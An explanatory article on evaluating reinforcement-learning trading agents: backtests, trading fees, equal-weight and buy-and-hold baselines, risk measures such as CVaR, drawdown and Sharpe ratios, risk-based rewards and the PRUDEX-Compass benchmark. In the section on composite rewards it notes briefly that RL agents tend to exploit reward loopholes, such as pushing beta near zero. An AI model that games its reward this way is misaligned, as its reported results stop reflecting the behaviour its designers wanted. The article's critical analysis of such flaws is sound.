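# How reinforcement-learning trading methods are evaluated on risk control, extreme markets and reliability

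## How a trading agent learns and how a backtest scores it

A trading agent is a program that repeatedly observes a market and decides what to buy, sell or hold. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to produce such a program without writing the trading rule by hand. The program tries out actions and receives a numerical score for each, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher total score over time. RL was first applied to finance in the mid-1990s, but most of the work is more recent. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) reviewed 167 publications from 1996 to 2022, of which only 27.5% came out before 2016.

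In older machine-learning systems, a model usually forecast prices and a separate rule turned the forecasts into trades. Good forecasts can still lead to bad trades, for instance when the fee is larger than the predicted gain. RL trains the trading decision itself, taking fees and other constraints into account.

Almost all of this research uses recorded prices. A backtest replays a period of those prices and computes what a strategy would have earned. Most papers judge an agent by that profit.

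### State, action, reward and policy

A trading agent might manage an account that can hold two stocks and cash. Each day the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state. In *PRUDEX-Compass* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for RL trading methods, the state combines technical indicators (numbers computed from past prices, such as the average of the last five days relative to today's price) with the agent's current position and remaining cash. The agent then chooses an action, here a list of weights that add up to one and set the share of the account to put in cash and in each stock. The reward is the change in the account's value by the next step. The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions, in practice a neural network.

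Training teaches the agent to maximize its total reward over time rather than just the next day's gain, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent goes through the same history repeatedly. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained each of their agents for 1,200 episodes on data from the Taiwanese stock market.

The account's value follows from the weights and the price changes:

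$$v_{t+1} = v_t \sum_{i=0}^{M} w_t^i \, \frac{p_{t+1}^i}{p_t^i}$$

Here $v_t$ is the value at time $t$, $w_t^i$ the weight of asset $i$ and $p_t^i$ its price. Asset 0 is cash, whose price never changes, and $M$ is the number of other assets.

Suppose the account starts with 10,000 dollars in cash, and the agent chooses weights of 0.2 for cash, 0.5 for stock A and 0.3 for stock B. It buys 5,000 dollars of A and 3,000 dollars of B. By the next day A has risen 4% and B has fallen 2%. Without fees the new value is

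10,000 × (0.2 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.04 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 10,140 dollars,

and the reward is 140.

Trading fees reduce the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a fee of 0.3% of the value of every trade. At that rate, the agent pays 24 dollars in cash on its 8,000-dollar stock purchase and ends the day with 10,116 dollars. Its reward falls from 140 to 116, so a 0.3% fee takes about a sixth of the gain.

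Keeping the weights constant also costs money, because the agent has to trade whenever prices shift them. After the price moves, A makes up about 51% of the account and B about 29%. To get back to 50% and 30%, the agent has to sell roughly 142 dollars of A and buy 95 dollars of B, for a fee of about 71 cents. Calculating the exact fee is slightly circular, because the fee shrinks the account, which changes the amounts that match the target weights, which changes the fee. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem*, Jiang, Xu and Liang (2017) account for this by multiplying the account's value by a "transaction remainder factor", a number slightly below one that they compute by repeated approximation. The share of the account lost to the fee is roughly the commission rate times the sum of the absolute changes in the stocks' weights.

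Small daily fees add up. The median agent in Lin and colleagues' study paid 2.81 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), which reduced its return by 29.4 percentage points over a test of about a year and a half.

### Five common algorithms

The set-up above does not specify how to improve the policy. Most of the algorithms used in trading papers are actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and a second, the critic, predicts future reward. Five algorithms appear repeatedly in these papers.

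- A2C (advantage actor-critic) shifts the actor towards actions that did better than the critic predicted, which makes the updates less noisy.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) clips its training objective so that a single update gains nothing from changing the policy a lot, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), handles continuous actions such as portfolio weights and can learn from experience that earlier versions of the policy gathered.
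- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), adds a second critic to DDPG, uses the lower of the two estimates and updates the policy less often.
- SAC (soft actor-critic), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced, maximises reward while keeping the agent's actions as random as possible, so that it goes on exploring.

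### The backtest

In the environment of Gort and colleagues, a replay starts with cash and no holdings. The agent receives the first state and returns an action. The program carries out the trade, looks up the next prices in the historical record, computes the reward and gives the agent the next state. This repeats until the data run out. The equity curve, which most trading papers print, plots the account's value at every step.

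An agent's score on its training data is weak evidence of how it would perform on new data, so researchers split the record into three consecutive periods for training, validation and testing. Lin and colleagues trained their agents on data from 2016 to 2021, used 2022 to 2024 for validation, which means choosing which saved version of each agent to keep, and tested on January 2025 to July 2026. The order matters because randomly shuffling the days would let an agent learn from days after those it is tested on. Even with the right order, a researcher who tries many versions and reports the best one can end up with a strategy that fits chance patterns in past data.

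The recorded prices occurred without the agent, so the replay can stand in for a live market only if the agent's trades would not have moved them. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption as two hypotheses: every order goes through immediately at the last price, and the agent's capital is too small to influence the market. Sun and colleagues use an environment with a similar assumption, and Pippas and colleagues count it among the field's usual simplifications.

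For a small account in heavily traded shares this is close to the truth. A large order is another matter, since it uses up the best offers and fills the rest at worse prices. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, cite an empirical rule for the size of the effect:

$$I = Y \sigma \sqrt{Q/V}$$

Trading a quantity $Q$ of a stock moves its price by $I = Y\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$, where $V$ is the stock's average daily volume, $\sigma$ is its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its returns), and $Y$ is a constant, typically between 0.5 and 1. With $Y = 1$ and a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2%, and an order for 4% moves it by 0.4%. A flat percentage fee applies the same rate to both orders.

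Abbade and Costa then trained agents on the stocks of the NASDAQ 100 index under two cost models, a flat 0.1% fee and one in which costs grow with order size and volatility. In their stock-trading environment, with tuned settings, PPO returned 34% on unseen data under the flat fee and TD3 returned 24%. Under the second model, TD3 did better, returning 30% to PPO's 25%. Abbade and Costa report only one backtest per configuration, which is weak evidence for any ranking because training results depend partly on chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in trading behaviour. TD3 with default settings traded 19% of its portfolio a day under the flat fee but 1% under the second model, and its daily costs fell from $200,000 to $8,000.

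### Equal weight and buy-and-hold

Nearly everything makes a profit in a rising market, so a researcher has to compare an agent with a strategy that needs no skill to find out whether the agent contributed anything. Two such strategies are standard.

The equal-weight portfolio, which Sun and colleagues call the market average, puts the same amount of money in every asset. Buy-and-hold buys once and never trades again. If both start with 5,000 dollars in each of A and B from the earlier example, their holdings are worth 5,200 and 4,900 dollars a day later. An equal-weight portfolio that rebalances daily then sells 150 dollars of A and buys 150 dollars of B. Buy-and-hold doesn't trade, so it pays no trading costs and A becomes a larger share of the account.

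The experiment of Lin and colleagues shows what happens to an impressive profit once these baselines stand next to it. They trained 100 PPO agents to pick 15 stocks out of 103:

| Strategy, January 2025 to July 2026 | Return after fees |
|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold, all 103 stocks | +240.1% |
| Equal weight, rebalanced daily | +218.1% |
| PPO agents (median of 100) | +189.7% |
| Random choice of 15 stocks, trading as often as the agents (median of 200) | +189.1% |

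A gain of 190% in a year and a half looks like a triumph. Yet only 29 of the 100 agents beat buy-and-hold, and the median agent did about as well as random picks. (All of these returns are too rosy, since the data contain only companies whose shares kept trading throughout. That flatters every row of the table.)

Finance researchers knew long before this that an equally weighted portfolio is hard to beat. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared it with 14 portfolio models on seven datasets, and no model was consistently better on data not used to fit it. Errors in estimating the models' inputs cancelled out the gains from optimising. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. More models beat equal weighting on some datasets, but none beat it on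 all of them.

RL agents sometimes beat an equal-weight portfolio. *Standard Market Environments for Financial Reinforcement Learning* reports higher annual returns for RL agents in two stock and two cryptocurrency environments. But readers can only tell whether an agent beats a baseline if the paper includes the comparison and deducts trading costs. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 75 trading tests from papers in a neighbouring field, trading systems built with language models rather than RL agents. Of these tests, 51% deducted no trading costs, and only 63% included a buy-and-hold or index baseline.

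### Two agents with the same profit

Suppose an agent does beat the baselines. Final profit still leaves out much of what an investor cares about. Here are two invented agents, each starting the year with 10,000 dollars:

| | Start | March | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 11,000 | 11,500 | 12,000 |
| Agent 2 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 | 9,000 | 12,000 |

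Both agents made 20% over the year, but Agent 2 lost half its value between March and June. An investor who had to withdraw in June would have gained 10% with Agent 1 and lost 25% with Agent 2. Someone who joined Agent 2 in March, after its strong first quarter, would still be down 20% at the end of the year.

An investor has reason to ask how much the agent can lose along the way, how it performs in a market shock, and whether its results would recur. Measures such as maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, help answer the first question. The other two need different tests, because a single equity curve covers one stretch of history and usually one training run.

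A test period may not include a shock, and calm or rising markets can make an agent look better than it is. Researchers call a stretch of time with similar market behaviour, such as a steady rise or a volatile fall, a market regime. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) reports one PPO agent's results by period. In the rally from May 2020 to December 2021, the agent made 145%, against 111% for an equal-weight portfolio bought and held throughout. In March and April 2020, during the COVID crash, it lost 10% while the passive portfolio gained 2%. In the falling market of 2022, it lost 39%, against 29% for the passive portfolio. A backtest on the rally alone would have shown the agent outperforming. In the paper's comparison across fee levels, the agent trailed the passive portfolio at every fee from 0.05% to 2%.

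Training adds uncertainty because it uses random numbers, for example for the network's initial settings and the actions the agent tries while exploring. The random seed fixes these numbers, and a different seed can produce a different policy from the same data and code. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Henderson and colleagues on simulated physical-control tasks, in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. In trading, results may vary even when the seed is fixed. When Lin and colleagues ran the same seed five times, the agents' test returns, measured against a baseline, spanned 390 percentage points.

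## Measures of risk and of return per unit of risk

Finance has separate risk measures for how much a trading agent's portfolio fluctuates in value in an ordinary month, how bad its worst months are, and how far it has fallen from its highest point. Papers on trading agents usually report one or two of these measures alongside profit, as well as a ratio of return to risk.

A small example is enough to compute all of them. Suppose a portfolio starts at 100 and has these values at the end of each of the next six months:

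100, 110, 99, 104, 88, 97, 112

A portfolio with monthly returns of +10.0%, −10.0%, +5.1%, −15.4%, +10.2% and +15.5% gains 12% over the six months. The average monthly return is 2.56%, and six times that is 15.4%. The two totals differ because a gain and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel. For example, a portfolio worth 100 that rises 10% and then falls 10% is worth 99. Measures that use the average return therefore slightly overstate the actual gain, and the gap widens as returns get more volatile.

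### Volatility and downside deviation

Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1-\bar r)^2+(r_2-\bar r)^2+\dots+(r_T-\bar r)^2}{T-1}}$$

Here $r_t$ is the return in period $t$, $\bar r$ the average return and $T$ the number of periods. The example has a volatility of 12.4% a month. (Some software divides by $T$ instead of $T-1$, which gives 11.3%. With a year of daily returns the choice hardly matters.)

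A month far above the average adds as much to volatility as a month equally far below it, and few investors lose sleep over the first kind. Downside deviation leaves the gains out. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, use this version:

$$\sigma_{\text{down}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,-r_t)^2}$$

Every month with a gain enters the sum as zero. Only the two losing months contribute, and the result is 7.5%.

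### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a threshold: the loss that the portfolio exceeds in no more than a stated share $\alpha$ of periods. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR, also called expected shortfall) is the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$. If $L$ is the loss in one period, then

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{\ell : P(L>\ell)\le\alpha\}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u\,du$$

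For the worst 25% of months, the VaR is 10%, because only one month in six lost more than that. A quarter of six months is 1.5 months, so the CVaR averages all of the worst month and half of the second-worst, which gives (15.4 + 0.5 × 10) / 1.5 = 13.6%. If the worst month had lost 60% instead, the CVaR would rise to 43% but the VaR would still be 10%, which is a good reason for anyone worried about crashes to prefer CVaR.

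CVaR needs a lot of data from days that are rare. Researchers usually look at the worst 5% or 1% of cases. In a year of about 252 trading days, the worst 5% is about 13 days and the worst 1% is two or three, so one unusual day can change the estimate a lot. In the six-month example, 5% of the six monthly returns is less than one return, so VaR and CVaR both equal the single worst return. A longer test helps, but the estimate still won't reflect crashes if none occurred during the test.

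### Maximum drawdown

As a share of the peak, maximum drawdown is

$$\text{MDD} = \max_{s\le t}\frac{v_s-v_t}{v_s}$$

where $v_t$ is the portfolio's value at time $t$. The example peaked at 110 and later fell to 88, a drawdown of 20%. The partial recovery to 104 in between made no new high, so the whole slide counts as one drawdown.

Drawdown depends on the order of the returns, which none of the measures above do. Swap the third and fourth months, so that the two losses come one after the other:

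100, 110, 99, 83.8, 88, 97, 112

Only one value has changed, but the fall from 110 is now 23.8%. Here are both versions, including three ratios that the next part defines:

| Measure | Losses apart | Losses adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 12% | 12% |
| Volatility, monthly | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Downside deviation, monthly | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| CVaR, worst quarter of months | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Sharpe ratio, annualised | 0.72 | 0.72 |
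| Sortino ratio, annualised | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Maximum drawdown | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| Calmar ratio | 1.27 | 1.07 |

CVaR measures bad periods individually and ignores consecutive losses, according to *On a Convex Measure of Drawdown Risk* (2014), but investors experience losses in sequence. A hedge fund may have a stop-loss, a preset loss at which it sells, and Nouri (2006), in *Expected Maximum Drawdowns Under Constant and Stochastic Volatility*, gives the chance of hitting one as a reason to estimate drawdowns. With a stop-loss of 22%, the first portfolio stays invested and earns its 12%, while the second is sold at its lowest point.

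Maximum drawdown also doesn't shrink when a calm period follows a loss. Adding six flat months to the end of the example lowers volatility from 12.4% to 8.5% and downside deviation from 7.5% to 5.3%, but maximum drawdown stays at 20%. CFA Institute's *Sculpting Investment Portfolios Maximum Drawdown and Optimal Portfolio Strategy* (2013) presents this as an advantage, because it keeps investors aware of the worst outcome during calm periods.

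Measured drawdown also depends on how often the portfolio is valued. If the portfolio had fallen to 80 in the middle of the fourth month, month-end values would not show it, and the true drawdown would be 27%. Nouri warns that this puts funds measured more frequently at a disadvantage. Drawdowns from backtests with daily prices and those with monthly prices therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

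### The Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios

A high return may just be the result of large bets. The ratios divide by a measure of risk to adjust for that:

$$\text{Sharpe}=\frac{\bar r-r_f}{\sigma},\qquad \text{Sortino}=\frac{\bar r-r_f}{\sigma_{\text{down}}},\qquad \text{Calmar}=\frac{R_{\text{ann}}}{\text{MDD}}$$

The risk-free rate $r_f$ is the return on a safe investment, such as short-term government debt, and $R_{\text{ann}}$ is the annual return. Strictly, the Sharpe ratio is calculated from the difference between the portfolio's return and the alternative investment's return in each period, by dividing the average of those differences by their standard deviation. *The Sharpe Ratio* (Gundersen, 2022) explains that the result is called the information ratio if the alternative is a benchmark strategy instead of safe debt.

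With a risk-free rate of zero, the example has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.21 and a monthly Sortino ratio of 0.34.

An agent can't raise its Sharpe ratio simply by betting more. Suppose the investor puts half the money in cash and rebalances every month. Each return halves, the volatility drops to 6.2% and the maximum drawdown to 10.1%, but the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.21. Two agents with the same Sharpe ratio can therefore have very different drawdowns, and the ratio alone doesn't show how much money is at risk.

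### Annualisation

A Sharpe ratio depends on the length of the period over which each return is measured, so researchers convert monthly and daily results to a yearly scale to compare them. Over $n$ periods, an average return of $\bar r$ per period adds up to $n\bar r$. If the returns are independent, their variances also add up, so volatility grows only by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The Sharpe ratio therefore grows by a factor of $n/\sqrt n=\sqrt n$.

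A monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.21 becomes 0.72 after multiplication by $\sqrt{12}$, and volatility goes from 12.4% a month to 43% a year. Had the same six returns been daily, the factor would have been $\sqrt{252}$ and the Sharpe ratio 3.28. (Six returns are of course hopelessly few. The Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of returns is the t-statistic of the average excess return, as *Sharpe Ratio* (2023) notes, and here that is only 0.5.)

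The independence assumption often fails. When gains tend to follow gains and losses tend to follow losses, returns over long periods vary more than the square-root rule implies, so the annualised ratio is too high. The ratio is too low when returns tend to reverse. Lin and Chou make the same objection to simulations that draw past returns in random order, since shuffling removes any dependence between them.

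The annual return in the Calmar ratio needs to be compounded. Srivastava and colleagues raise the growth factor over the whole test to the power of 252 divided by the number of trading days. The same calculation in months gives the example portfolio, which grew 12% in six months, an annual return of $1.12^{12/6}-1=25.4\%$. Dividing this by the 20% drawdown gives a Calmar ratio of 1.27. Multiplying the average monthly return by twelve instead gives an annual return of 30.7% and a reported Calmar ratio of 1.54 for the same portfolio.

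### Where the ratios mislead

A better result can lower the Sharpe ratio. An agent with monthly returns of 2%, 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% and 1% has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 2.74. If the last month's return were 10% instead, the ratio would fall to 0.87. *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk* (2008) argues that volatility penalises an asset even when it favours gains. The Sortino ratio avoids this problem, at least as defined above.

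The opposite failure, in which the Sharpe ratio misses the risk of a rare large loss, is more dangerous. A strategy that gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 20% in the other, much like selling insurance against crashes, has an average return of 0.79% a month and a volatility of about 2.1%. A second strategy that gains 2.9% or loses 1.3% each month with equal probability has about the same average, volatility and annualised Sharpe ratio (about 1.3), but its worst monthly loss is 1.3%, compared with 20% for the first.

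That result includes the bad month, but if each month has an independent 1% chance of the crash, a five-year test has a 55% chance of containing no crash. The insurance seller then has 60 straight monthly gains of 1%, zero volatility and an infinite Sharpe ratio. The Sortino and Calmar ratios are also infinite, so switching to another ratio doesn't fix a test that lacks a crash.

Negative ratios of return to risk are close to useless for ranking agents. If two agents both lose 5%, one with a volatility of 10% and the other with 20%, their Sharpe ratios are −0.5 and −0.25. The riskier agent ranks higher because dividing the same loss by a larger volatility gives a ratio closer to zero.

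A published example comes from the results of Sun and colleagues on Chinese stocks in 2018:

| Average of five training runs | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | −6.86% | −6.56% |
| Volatility | 0.67% | 0.59% |
| Maximum drawdown | 22.3% | 20.5% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| Sortino ratio | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Calmar ratio | −0.14 | −0.25 |

PPO lost less than A2C, with lower volatility and a shallower drawdown, yet it is worse on all three ratios. Averaging may explain part of this, since the average of five ratios can differ from the ratio of the averages, and A2C's runs varied a lot. A reader who looked only at the ratios would wrongly pick A2C, so in a losing year it makes more sense to compare return and risk separately.

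### Drawdown and the length of the test

As a test gets longer, its maximum drawdown can stay the same or grow, but it can never shrink. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004), by Malik Magdon-Ismail, Amir Atiya and two colleagues, derives how fast it grows in a simple model. Brownian motion with drift is a random path that gains $\mu$ per year on average and fluctuates around that trend with volatility $\sigma$. Finance uses it as a basic model of the logarithm of a price. Over a long test of $T$ years, the expected maximum drawdown is approximately

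$$E[\text{MDD}]\approx\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\left(0.635+\tfrac12\ln T+\ln\dfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) & \text{if } \mu>0\\[2ex] 1.253\,\sigma\sqrt T & \text{if } \mu=0\\[1ex] -\mu T-\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\mu} & \text{if } \mu<0\end{cases}$$

When a portfolio's value has a positive drift, it keeps reaching new highs, and each new high ends the current drawdown. Exceeding the previous maximum drawdown requires an increasingly unlikely run of losses, so the maximum grows only logarithmically with the length of the test. Without drift, the typical distance from a past peak grows with the square root of time. With a negative drift, the value may never return to its old peak, and the drawdown grows roughly in proportion to the length of the test.

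For a volatility of 20% a year, the formulas give these results, converted from logarithms into percentage falls:

| Drift per year | 10-year test | 40-year test |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | 35% | 51% |
| 0 | 55% | 80% |
| −10% | 75% | 99% |

Tests of trading agents are usually much shorter, but the problem is the same. With zero drift and the same volatility, the formula gives a fall of about 22% in a one-year test and 39% in a four-year test. A paper may report 22% rather than 39% only because its test was shorter.

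The Calmar ratio also depends on the length of the test. In the top row of the table, the annual return is the same in both tests, but the Calmar ratio falls from about 0.30 to 0.21 because the longer test has a deeper drawdown. The Calmar ratio has no simple square-root correction like the one for the Sharpe ratio, so CFA Institute advises comparing Calmar ratios only over exactly the same period. *Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) gives scaling laws for comparing track records of different lengths, but these rest on the same model.

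Expected drawdown is an average over many possible paths, while a backtest shows only one. In an example from the software company MathWorks, a fund had a maximum drawdown of 18.1%, which is consistent with the model's expected value of 15.5%. The gap can be much larger. For an asset similar to the S&P 500 index of US shares, with a drift of 10% and a volatility of 20%, Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, calculate a one-in-ten chance of a drawdown deeper than 52.3% within ten years, compared with about 35% in the table above. Over a hundred years, the one-in-ten threshold is 70.5%. An agent with a shallower drawdown than its rival in one backtest may therefore just have had a luckier path.

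Drawdowns in real markets can be worse than the model predicts, because it assumes independent returns. Petroni and Rotundo (2007), in *Effectiveness of Measures of Performance During Speculative Bubbles*, simulated 1,000 paths for each of nine degrees of dependence between returns. When rises tended to follow rises and falls tended to follow falls, the expected drawdown grew faster than the logarithmic formula predicts. Their index of this tendency is 0.5 for independent returns. They estimated it at 0.65 for the Brazilian stock market and 0.63 for the German one in the run-up to crashes, although such estimates are unreliable on short records.

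### One name, several formulas

All this assumes that everybody computes the measures in the same way, and they don't. MathWorks' *Using Maximum and Expected Maximum Drawdown* warns that the definitions of drawdown-type measures are not yet standard. The same goes for the ratios in papers on trading agents. On the six monthly returns from the example, common variants give the following:

| Name | Variant | Result |
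|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | monthly, no risk-free rate | 0.21 |
| | annualised, no risk-free rate | 0.72 |
| | annualised, risk-free rate of 0.4% a month | 0.60 |
| Sortino ratio | annualised, downside deviation over all months | 1.18 |
| | annualised, standard deviation of the losing months only | 2.33 |
| Calmar ratio | compound annual return / drawdown | 1.27 |
| | total return over the test / drawdown | 0.60 |
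| | average monthly return / drawdown | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues define the Sharpe ratio without a risk-free rate, as do Felizardo, Costa and colleagues (2022) in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems*, a survey of 29 papers. Srivastava and colleagues subtract the risk-free rate from the return. The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cautious agent earns 6% a year with a volatility of 4%, and a bolder one earns 15% with a volatility of 12%. Their Sharpe ratios are 1.5 and 1.25 without a risk-free rate, but 0.25 and 0.83 after subtracting a risk-free rate of 5%.

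Time scales also get mixed up, even within one table. For US stocks in 2021, Sun and colleagues report that A2C had a return of 12.4%, a volatility of 0.78% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.03. A reader who divides the first number by the second gets 16. The numbers only fit together if 0.78% is the daily volatility, which is about 12.4% a year, and the Sharpe ratio is annual. The paper's formula doesn't mention annualisation. (Its appendix also describes volatility in words as the variance, the square of the standard deviation, while the symbols show the standard deviation.)

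Petroni and Rotundo report daily Sharpe ratios. They give 0.21 for the Brazilian stock index before its 1997 crash, which is about 3.3 when annualised. Without that conversion, the index would seem to have done much worse than A2C, whose ratio is 1.03. But the index's high ratio covers only the rising part of a bubble, so it doesn't reflect the crash that followed.

Srivastava and colleagues calculate downside deviation by averaging the squared losses over all periods, so both the size and the frequency of losses count. Sun and colleagues define it as the standard deviation of the negative returns, which measures how much the losses differ from each other. Taken literally, this is a strange measure of risk, because an agent that loses exactly 15% in each of its bad months has a downside deviation of zero. The Sortino ratio in the example nearly doubles under this definition because the two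 losses, 10% and 15.4%, are fairly similar.

Within one paper, these choices have a limited effect on comparisons between agents because the paper uses the same formula for all of them. The risk-free rate is the exception, as the two agents above show. Published Sharpe ratios from different papers are barely comparable unless someone has recomputed them from the returns. The deflated Sharpe ratio, a variant that corrects for having chosen the best of many trials, is on a different scale.

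### When the risk measure is the reward

Besides using these measures to evaluate trained agents, researchers can include one in the reward, so that the agent learns to improve it. Of the 29 papers in the survey by Felizardo and colleagues, nine used the Sharpe ratio or a variant of it as a reward, and others used the Calmar or Sortino ratio.

A Sharpe ratio is calculated over a whole series of returns, but many training algorithms require a reward after every step. The differential Sharpe ratio provides one by keeping running averages of the returns and of their squares, which are enough to compute the Sharpe ratio. The agent's reward is the amount by which the latest return raises or lowers that ratio.

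Srivastava and colleagues worry that an agent trained on any single measure will exploit it. Their 2025 composite reward combines four:

$$\mathcal R = w_1R_{\text{ann}} - w_2\,\sigma_{\text{down}} + w_3\,\frac{\bar r_p-\bar r_b}{\beta} + w_4\,\frac{R_{\text{ann}}-r_f}{\beta}$$

The first two terms are the annual return and the downside deviation. The third is the portfolio's average return minus the benchmark's, $\bar r_p-\bar r_b$, divided by beta ($\beta$), the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1 tends to move 1% when the market moves 1%. The fourth term, the Treynor ratio, is like a Sharpe ratio with beta in place of volatility. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ represent the investor's priorities. Srivastava and colleagues trained an agent for each combination in a grid of weights that add up to one, then compared how the agents did on historical data.

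The six-month example shows how the terms interact. Assume a beta of 1, a benchmark that averaged 1% a month, a risk-free rate of zero and equal weights of 0.25. The reward is

0.25 × (25.4% − 7.5% + 1.6% + 25.4%) = 11.2%.

The risk penalty looks small partly because the return is annual and the downside deviation is monthly. If the deviation were annualised, it would be 26% and the reward would drop to 6.6%. Annualising a daily deviation multiplies it by almost 16. Srivastava and colleagues note that one may rescale the terms, but unless a paper gives the scaling, readers can't tell from its weights how cautious the agent is.

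Swapping the third and fourth months again, together with the market's returns for those months, changes none of the four terms. The maximum drawdown rises from 20% to 23.8% but the reward stays the same, so the agent gets no extra reward for the shallower fall. Srivastava and colleagues write that a larger downside term indicates greater drawdowns, which is often true but not always.

The reward also divides by beta, and the proof that it stays within bounds assumes that beta stays well above zero, for example at 0.3 or more. But the agent can hold short positions, which gain when a stock falls, and these can push beta down to zero or below. An annual return of 5% with a beta of 0.05 has a Treynor ratio of 1, four times that of a 25% return with a beta of 1. With a negative beta, the sign flips and a profit lowers the reward. It is unknown whether the agent ever exploited this loophole,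 but RL agents tend to exploit flaws of this kind.

Srivastava and colleagues then grade the agent on annual return, maximum drawdown, Sharpe ratio, Sortino ratio, beta and the share of profitable trades. The reward already contains annual return, the two quantities that make up the Sortino ratio, and two terms that use beta. Good scores on these three measures show that training worked and, if the data are new, that the result carried over to another period. They are weak evidence that the agent is safe more broadly, because training pushed it to score well on these particular measures, which leave some risks out. Similarly, training on the Sharpe ratio rewards an agent for behaving like the insurance seller above if the training data contain no crash.

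Maximum drawdown is the more informative measure here because the agent's reward doesn't include it. On the shares of the chip maker NVIDIA, the agent's maximum drawdown was 8%, against up to 15% for competing strategies from a trading platform, and its peak profit was 42% against 38%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the competitors differ from the agent in every other respect too. Srivastava and colleagues report neither a control agent trained on profit alone nor repeated runs with different seeds. They compare their best-looking result, an annual return of 36.4% on the shares of Broadcom, another chip company, with the long-run average return of the S&P 500 rather than with the obvious baseline of holding Broadcom.

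Training an agent to limit drawdown does not guarantee small drawdowns on new data. DeepTrader, one of the methods that Sun and colleagues tested, includes maximum drawdown in its reward. Among eight methods on US stocks, it had the shallowest average drawdown in 2020, at 34.9%, but the second deepest in 2021, at 19.1%. It also had the second deepest on Chinese stocks in 2020, at 31.5%. These ranks are noisy, because the differences between methods are often no larger than the spread between training runs, but they give little evidence that DeepTrader learned to avoid drawdowns in general. DeepTrader also differs from the other methods in more than its reward, so the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect. A better experiment would train the same algorithm on the same data with several rewards, and evaluate all the agents on a risk measure that none of the rewards contains.

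## PRUDEX-Compass, a benchmark that scores six qualities

In March 2023, Sun and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published PRUDEX-Compass to judge trading agents on more than profit. Its name comes from the six qualities it scores, called axes: profitability, risk control, universality, diversity, reliability and explainability. The benchmark includes price data, code for eight RL methods and a compass chart that displays all six qualities. It is a good case for studying what happens when researchers turn many measures into a few scores, although its data end in 2021 and other benchmarks have appeared since.

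### Six axes and 17 measures

The inner part of the compass is a hexagon with one score from 0 to 100 for each axis. A mark halfway out stands for 50, the level of the market average (the equal-weight portfolio). Around the hexagon runs a ring with a slot for each of 17 measures:

| Axis | Measures on the outer ring |
|---|---|
| Profitability | profit, alpha decay, equity curve |
| Risk control | risk, risk-adjusted profit, extreme markets |
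| Universality | countries, asset types, time scales |
| Diversity | t-SNE map, entropy, correlation, heatmap of holdings |
| Reliability | performance profile, variability across seeds, rolling windows, rank comparison |
| Explainability | none |

The measures differ in kind. Entropy describes an agent's portfolio, while a t-SNE map, which plots data with many features as points on a flat surface, shows how much the test markets differ from each other. Alpha decay, the loss of a strategy's edge as markets change, has a slot on the ring, but Sun and colleagues list metrics for it as future work.

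A mark on the ring means only that researchers reported the measure, so an agent that lost everything in a crash test gets the same mark as one that did well. Researchers fill in the ring themselves. According to *Evaluation Toolkits*, the documentation for a later platform from the same group called TradeMaster, users enter the six scores and a true or false for each measure into a file, and a script draws the chart. The documentation counts 16 measures rather than 17.

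### Four markets and eight methods

To show the compass in use, Sun and colleagues ran eight methods on four markets:

| Market | Assets | Prices | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks | 29 | daily | January 2012 to December 2021 |
| Chinese stocks | 47 | hourly | June 2016 to September 2020 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 9 | daily | January 2016 to July 2021 |
| Foreign exchange | 22 | daily | January 2000 to December 2019 |

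PRUDEX-Compass dropped every asset with missing prices, so its data exclude failed companies, as do the data of Lin and colleagues. This probably makes all the returns look too good.

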